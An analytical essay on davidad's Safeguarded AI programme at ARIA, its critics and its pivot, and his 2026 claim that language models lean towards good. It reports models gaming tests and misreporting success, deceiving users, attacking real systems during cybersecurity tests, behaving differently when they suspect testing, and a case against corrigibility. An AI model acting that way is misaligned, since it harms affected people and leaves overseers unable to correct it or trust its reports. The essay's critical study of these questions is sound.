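davidad's claim that a false hypothesis would show before deployment holds when the failure leaves something missing, such as a proof or a world model. But a world model that looks finished and is wrong in one place will pass every formal step, just as an incomplete specification will.

davidad knew of one such danger. An AI might work out from the model that the real physics must differ from it, and exploit the difference. He thought that there were few holes of this kind and that people could patch them. That was an intuition, and the holes that matter may have nothing to do with fundamental physics.

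Data can expose some of a model's errors, but slowly. A sample calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues needs a model that is wrong at most once in a million steps. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes three million independent steps without a mismatch, or almost six years of observation at one step a minute. A new policy may then take the system into conditions that did not occur in those years.

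The main defence after deployment is a monitor that compares the model with incoming data. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But a monitor helps only if the error affects something it measures, early enough for the backup controller to act. If a grid model underestimates how fast a new pattern of loads wears out transformers, voltage and frequency may match its predictions for months, and the first mismatch may come only when a transformer fails. davidad's promise of a flop rather than a catastrophe therefore fails for the world model and the specification, the two parts of the plan that people have to get right by judgement.

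Small trials would be a better way to find out early. When a commenter called the plan "far too ambitious" and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours, davidad agreed. The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's explainer accordingly called for starting in 2023 with a toy version of the method in a Super Mario game. About two years later, one of the two found that nobody had built it, and gave the "complete lack" of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. Another commenter, who had spent half a year studying the relevant mathematics, could not work out what the toy was supposed to be. ARIA later asked for a demonstration of the gatekeeper in a video game.

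### Too slow and too costly

Kolly and Segerie thought that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the plan was carried out. The plan would also need AI close to human level to write the world model, so it could start only when the AI race was most intense. The roadmap called for a formal arrangement with the companies in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and then an international consortium by 2029. A later reviewer doubted that the method could produce even a provably safe robot factory, which seemed about the minimum for useful AI.

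Hatfield-Dodds expected verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that building only tools that answer questions would not help, because anyone could turn such a tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it which action to take next and pass the answer to a robot. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old and ARIA's projects had only just started.

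On adoption, ARIA has since come to agree with the critics.

### ARIA drops two parts of the plan

ARIA had planned to award £18m for the machine learning part of the programme, and had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably reject all the applicants, because he expected most of the abilities the award was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" davidad hadn't realised this was possible, and quickly agreed.

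In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have used AI with safety guarantees in cyber-physical systems. First-phase projects could continue to their planned end, including one on drug supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The second phase was meant to help persuade governments and companies to adopt gatekeepers, but ARIA explained that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use a gatekeeper.

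Open models also add players to the game in davidad's first thesis, which had only two. If each of two developers is 90% likely to stay behind gatekeepers, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 81%. With 20 developers, the chance that all do is only 12%. A successful demonstration might have made each developer more likely to stay behind gatekeepers, but it could not have reduced the number of developers.

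### The second thesis

In the May 2026 programme thesis for ARIA, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, whoever controls it. The £18m went to an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software, models and control systems and prove things about them.

In Ammann's design, agents work in parallel on their own copies of a shared database. An agent can be required to submit a proof with each addition, and a small trusted checker decides whether to accept it. People cannot read everything the agents produce, so they concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, helped by software that looks for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. The toolkit is supposed to handle uncertain physical systems as well as code, so the mathematical work on world models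 continues. One of ARIA's *Funded projects*, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, develops certificates for requirements about how events unfold over time. These certificates are related to the danger score for the power grid.

In the November 2025 interview, davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a cybersecurity project, a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections but now use the internet, so attackers anywhere can try to get in. The specification might be that no message gets through unless an authorised sender signed it. The model would contain the firewall's code, the processor that runs it, and an attacker who can send any message. A proof would cover every possible message, including ones that no tester would think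 of. It would not cover a stolen key or a bribed operator unless the model included them.

Proving that outsiders can't break a firewall is much easier than the problem davidad started with, because a gatekeeper for a powerful AI needs a proof about what the AI's actions will do to the rest of the world.

There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that built verified software for real vehicles and had professional attackers try to break into it. According to ARIA, verified components held up under sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard. One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The proofs took a lot of labour, and the effort grew steeply with the size of the system. The bet behind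 ARIA's programme is that AI can do this work.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the prospect of better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter replied that a developer with a well-behaved and powerful AI gains little if a hostile state steals a copy. Ammann argued that AI that merely finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, while proof could eliminate whole classes of bugs. These are good reasons to do the work, but securing a power station doesn't prevent an AI from doing harm by some other route, so the new programme protects against fewer dangers than the old one was meant to.

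Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* describes a call for proposals, open from May to July 2026, that offered £2.5m to £3.5m for each "blue team" that builds and verifies software and £2m to £3m for a "red team" that attacks the results. By October ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It has since opened a rolling call for more blue teams, which work in eight-week sprints. According to a note on Dalrymple's 2023 document, ARIA regrouped its opportunity spaces in August without changing the field's remit or any active funding.

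### What AI-written proofs have changed

davidad's forecast that AI would soon be able to do the proving has held up well. In early 2025 Ammann noted that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In October 2026 Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported that Anthropic and the company Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. That is about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. Nobody will ever read them, and with a trustworthy checker nobody has to. The proofs are also about the compiled code that machines actually run, so they don't depend on a compiler having translated the programmers' text correctly.

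These results largely answer the objection that proof takes too much work, at least for software, and they make the search for certificates in davidad's original plan look far more feasible than it did in 2022. They do little to answer the other objections. A benchmark problem in mathematics comes with an exact statement, and a program runs on a processor whose designers wrote down what it does, but a city or an economy has no such statement or description. Even in software, the specification can be wrong. For example, a useless firewall that blocks every message would meet the requirement above, because it lets no unauthorised message through.

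In the November 2025 interview, davidad hoped that AI companies would train models on the toolkit's problems, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. But the blocked firewall would still pass the checker. As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the people who write the requirements, and increasingly on the AIs that help them. The original plan was supposed to work with an AI that nobody trusted. Ammann still wants a process that needs no blind trust, but according to the second thesis for ARIA, how much the agents can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The thesis leaves open whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

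## The 2026 view that language models already lean towards the good

By January 2026 davidad expected frontier models to do more than stay steerable. He thought the best of them had already learned what good conduct is and would probably get better at it as they helped build their successors. He set out this view in two written dialogues on LessWrong. In one, *Dialogue*, he defended it against Gabriel Alfour, who has fine-tuned many language models and wants AI development to slow down. In the other, he went through the reasoning and moral philosophy behind it with Vals, a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety.

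A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. davidad's example is the integral in calculus, which aliens would probably discover. His Natural Abstraction of Good is a concept of good conduct that doesn't depend on any particular mind. It concerns how to behave among many agents with different interests, so it covers more than being a helpful assistant. It sometimes conflicts with being helpful, for example when the user is wrong.

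In davidad's view, language models stopped merely copying human values and grasped the concept itself sometime between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Neorealism* had assumed that training always produces the most harmful of the systems that score equally well, but davidad now thought that training on human writing tends to produce a fairly good one. He put the remaining risk at 5 to 8%, which he still called unacceptable.

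### Why davidad would rather continue than pause

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a huge collection of human writing. davidad thinks the most efficient way for the network to become capable is to learn almost all human concepts, including moral ones, and find more coherent versions of them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, had no such pretraining. davidad still regards it as proof that people can build a cold optimiser with no morals.

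This is also his answer to researchers at MIRI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Many who agree think very few starting points lead anywhere good. davidad accepts this in one sense, since he guesses that specifying a good starting point takes gigabits of information. The chance of guessing a billion bits correctly is about one in 10^301,000,000, so a system that learned only from rewards would almost never find one. But human writing already contains the information, mixed with a lot of rubbish.

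After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the network's answers receive scores and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judges the answers, often against written principles such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Models also write text that developers use to train later models. davidad counts this as recursive self-improvement that has been under way since 2024. He thinks it works like reflection, in that each round picks out the wiser parts of what the model learned from people and the next round builds on them.

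davidad admits that this could have gone badly, because dangerous abilities might have grown faster than moral ones. A comparison of two models helped persuade him that it had not. OpenAI's o3, whose training he describes as more human-managed and heavier on RLVR, seemed to him further from good than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training he describes as more recursive and heavier on RLAIF. The mechanism is plausible. A program can pass its tests because it works or because it cheats, and whenever cheating earns a reward, training makes it more common. A judge that reads the whole answer can mark the cheating down. But models from two companies differ in far more than their mix of training methods, and davidad himself was the judge of which was closer to good.

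Finally, davidad thought a pause in 2023 would have been better, but that by 2026 "the only way out is through". He told Vals that the methods behind reasoning models were already fully available in open source and close to producing very dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and the manipulation of beliefs. If the leading companies stopped now, those dangers would remain, and the well-behaved AIs that could defend against them would not arrive. He wanted such AIs quickly, for example to rewrite all critical software with proofs.

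This is a good argument against a pause that binds only the most careful companies, but a weaker one for going faster. If frontier methods reach open models some months later, faster frontier progress also brings forward the attacks davidad wants to defend against.

In the same month, davidad warned in the Guardian that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he said that society can't assume these systems are reliable, and predicted that by late 2026 they would be able to automate a full day of research and development work. The warning agrees with the dialogues on speed and reliability, and a 5 to 8% risk of catastrophe is alarming enough to justify it. It fits less well with them on control. In the Guardian, davidad warned that AI might outcompete people in the areas they need to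 control their civilisation, but he told Vals that keeping the long-term future under recognisably human control was an "anti-goal". One can fear a sudden loss of control to unreliable machines and still welcome a slow handover to wise ones, though few readers of the warning would have guessed that he held the second view.

### Basins, attractors and a model that cheats at coding

davidad does not claim that present models are good enough to put in charge. An attractor is a state in which a process of change ends, as a ball rolling in a valley ends at the bottom. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends there. davidad claims only that the best models are in the basin, and the process he usually means is self-reflection or recursive self-improvement without outside interference.

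He also distinguishes between learning a concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it robustly, meaning even when somebody is working against it. A student who understands differentiation still makes mistakes in exams, but they are different from the mistakes of a student who doesn't, and practice is more likely to correct them. The understanding only has to be good enough to end the acute risk period without much collateral damage.

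A model might discuss ethical dilemmas well but, when asked to repair a program, quietly change the tests so that they pass and report success. If its answers on ethics are more than imitation, it has learned the concept. It acts on the concept by default in conversation but not in coding, and it doesn't do so robustly, because an ordinary coding task is enough to make it deceive someone. It is therefore not at the attractor, but it may still be in the basin if the cheating would fade once the model reviewed its own conduct and was trained according to its reviews.

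davidad agrees that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users. He blames reinforcement learning for coding, which involves little reflection and leads the model to associate coding with amorality, and system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a model, which are often full of threats in capital letters. But Alfour had already said that Claude deceives him in ordinary chats as well, which an explanation based on coding doesn't cover.

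A larger difficulty is that davidad's basin assumes a process without outside interference, while companies interfere all the time, partly with the kind of training that he thinks does harm. Constant interference can keep a model from reaching the bottom of the basin. davidad later answered that companies will hold back because misaligned products don't sell. That may work for misconduct that customers notice, but undetected lies don't reduce sales.

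Formal verification still has a role because a model can know what is good and yet make mistakes or lie. davidad wants people to trust that AI agents have "their heart in the right place" without trusting them to avoid mistakes, and he would require them to use verification tools in critical systems. By July 2026 he had added another use for proofs. Well-behaved AIs, which he mostly trusts, could prove things to one another, such as the safety of the software they exchange, and so form a coalition against rogue AIs. The 2022 plan instead used proofs to protect people from the AI that wrote them.

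### The moral philosophy

davidad believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, a position called moral realism. His own version starts from the idea that every mathematically consistent universe exists and that minds in some universes simulate others. These minds can't talk to each other, but each can work out what the others are likely to choose, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city may both head for the main station. Game theorists call such an obvious meeting place a Schelling point. According to davidad, the largest coalition of minds that coordinate in this way favours certain ways of living, and those are the ethical ones. Since nobody can send an army to another universe, the shared policy has to benefit every member. It also has to welcome diversity, because that brings in more members.

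A commenter called the theory "currently only a promissory note", and asked how robustly anyone can define the largest coalition, whether its aims are compatible with human flourishing in the near term, and why current AI development should lead AIs to join it. Those questions remain open. The last matters most for safety, because even a true theory of ethics doesn't protect people from an AI that isn't motivated to follow it.

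Davidad answered the objection that people disagree about ethics by noting that physicists disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet nobody concludes that physics has no laws. The comparison shows that disagreement alone proves little. But physicists largely agree on which observations would count against a theory, and moral philosophers have no comparable agreement.

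### Alignment with Awakening

davidad started an alignment initiative in April 2026, according to Your Undivided Attention's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself and to Us*. He explained his new approach in *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview published on 12 July. His model for a good AI is the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who acts entirely for the benefit of all beings. Such an AI would serve people without self-interest and refuse to let anyone use it for harm. davidad thinks the world's wisdom traditions have converged on real moral knowledge, much as Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians both found the quadratic equation. Developers could therefore give an AI a good start by training it more heavily on those traditions' texts.

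He had also turned against corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. He said it had been important before AI systems had any wisdom, but that developers should now aim for independent moral judgement. Giving up corrigibility is risky because it is most useful if davidad is wrong about the models and people need to correct them.

His advice to AI companies was "do not do RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In November 2025 he had hoped that they would train models on problems with a proof checker. He now conceded that this might be acceptable for current models, but expected more capable systems to get around the checker, for instance by proving a subtly wrong version of the theorem. He wanted models to grade their own attempts instead. He called Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction, which he blamed on too much reinforcement learning,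 and thought that Fable 5 was back on track.

davidad's estimate of the risk, which had been in the seventies in 2022, was now below 5%. He divided it into five parts of roughly one percentage point each:

- He is wrong that minds converge on wisdom.
- Solar farms that power AI outcompete people for the land they need to grow food.
- Somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone.
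- A country strikes first with military AI in the belief that it has the advantage.
- Two strong coalitions go to war, both good in many respects but strangely violent.

The first figure is remarkably low. In his 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI. If the risk without convergence were also 50%, a contribution of one percentage point would imply only a 2% chance that he is wrong about convergence.

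The total also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. davidad thinks biological humans' gradual loss of power is "100% inevitable" and not necessarily bad. In 2022, *AI Neorealism* counted a peaceful loss of humanity's say over the future as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who still counts it as one can't adopt the 5% figure. Separately, davidad gave a 20 or 30% chance of a somewhat dystopian concentration of power.

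He did not think humanity was being sensible. If countries and companies could coordinate, he would prefer a pause of about 12 years, which he thought would reduce the risk to about 2%. He thinks such a pause is politically infeasible, but that the United States and China could still agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, worried that future AIs might do months of work on one instruction but betray the user once in a thousand times. davidad agreed that this might happen and answered that AIs should work in groups. Suppose 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority (11 or more) defect on the same day is about 1.7 × 10^-28. If they share a flaw that makes them all defect at once, the daily chance is one in 1,000, or about 31% over a year.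 The group's safety therefore depends almost entirely on how different its members are. davidad thought that different system prompts would probably be enough, though he also wanted models from several companies.

### Can conversations show that a model is good?

davidad's confidence came back largely through talking to the models. He thinks that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, like himself, can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer tests don't capture the Natural Abstraction of Good at all. Alfour had expected davidad to be persuaded in this way. He accepts that impressions can count as evidence, but gives little weight to those of someone who has been immersed in the models for so long. People adapt to whatever they spend time with, he argues, and intelligence is no protection. Language models give many contradictory answers depending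 on the prompt, and each user keeps the ones that make sense to that user. Meanwhile, as models get better at matching human expectations, their failures get harder to notice. It is easier for a model to learn what people take to be good than to learn what is good.

Alfour also denies that there is a natural abstraction to find. He argues that if morality were like integration, people would by now have a standard definition and whole classes of solved problems. Instead, he says, moral intuitions and moral systems both fail badly outside everyday experience. davidad replied that people worked out the area of a circle centuries before anyone formalised the integral. He predicted that much of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

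Davidad acknowledges the danger of being fooled by language models. He said that as recently as 2024 he would have been suspicious of how he came to believe that they already lean towards the good, and that he would have stayed away from them if his goal had been his own "epistemic integrity". He wants some people never to use them, as a safeguard in case everyone else has been misled. He has twice stopped talking to them for a week, in late 2024 and in 2025. He still comes across subtle deceptions every day, but he attributes them to crude reinforcement learning and believes he can perceive a more truthful tendency underneath.

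Davidad recommended learning to spot ever subtler deceptions and pushing back on them. Alfour answered that this is a standard way to get fooled, because a person who no longer finds any lies may have reached the limit of what they can detect. The introduction to the July interview, which Fable 5 generated, contains the related point that a model that agrees with davidad might have grasped something real about goodness, or might be very good at reflecting what wise-sounding people approve of. If a wise answer is equally likely under both explanations, no number of wise answers is evidence for one over the other.

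Alfour's argument shows that other people shouldn't rely on davidad's impressions, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. Davidad very nearly agrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution, "I can't even transfer the evidence," and said it would be wrong for listeners to change their minds because of his conviction.

### Evidence that other people can check

In December 2025 an independent tester asked 22 models from five companies to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they would want to become more or less like each of 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" or "intelligent". The tester had scored each trait for how aligned it was, and measured the correlation between those scores and the models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

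| Company or model | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | about 0.62 to 0.73 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini | 0.73 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 0.58 |
| Google's models | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | 0.04 |

All the models opposed becoming more dishonest or harmful. Some of the pattern came from the models' preference for pleasant words. Correcting for this reduced the correlations for models outside xAI by 31 to 77%, though they remained significant, and turned the correlations for all the Grok models negative.

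The tester concluded that models become aligned because developers aim for it, rather than by drifting towards it. Grok shows that a developer can train a capable model with little of this preference, so learning from human writing isn't enough to produce it. But Grok doesn't refute the claim about the basin, because that claim excludes outside interference such as xAI's training. The results also give little support to davidad's preference for Anthropic's methods, since GPT-5-Mini did as well as Claude Opus 4.5.

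Self-reports are weak evidence because models learn in training which answers people approve of, and their answers here had no consequences. GPT-4o, for example, said it opposed becoming more sycophantic, although users widely criticised it for flattering them. The scores also counted obedience as a form of alignment, so the bodhisattva AI that davidad wants would have scored lower for its independence.

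Emergent misalignment is better evidence. Researchers found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code could also make it praise Hitler when asked about politicians. davidad infers that networks represent good and evil as opposite ends of one axis, so training on any virtue should improve the whole character. The finding suggests that models have learned a broad concept of good and bad, and that misalignment would probably show somewhere in a model's behaviour. But it is also evidence against robustness, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour was enough to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Nor can it show whether the axis represents what is good or what people call good.

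The most serious evidence is Anthropic's report, in disclosures that began at the end of July 2026, that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs to the contrary. davidad had described a possible cause in the July interview. In inoculation prompting, Anthropic tells Claude during training that it is in a test and that breaking the rules there is useful. davidad suspected that Claude learns from this to treat tests as games. He thought a good AI should treat simulations as real, because it can't be sure that they aren't.

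The UK AI Security Institute's findings, published in October, suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In one test, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such models act on the good by default, at least when they work as agents. The models may still have learned the concept of the good, and the results don't show where further self-improvement would take them.

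Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, which fits the improvement davidad expects. They also stated more often that they were being tested. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI argues that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching: "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." If so, good behaviour in later tests will be weaker evidence for davidad's view than it would have been in 2025.
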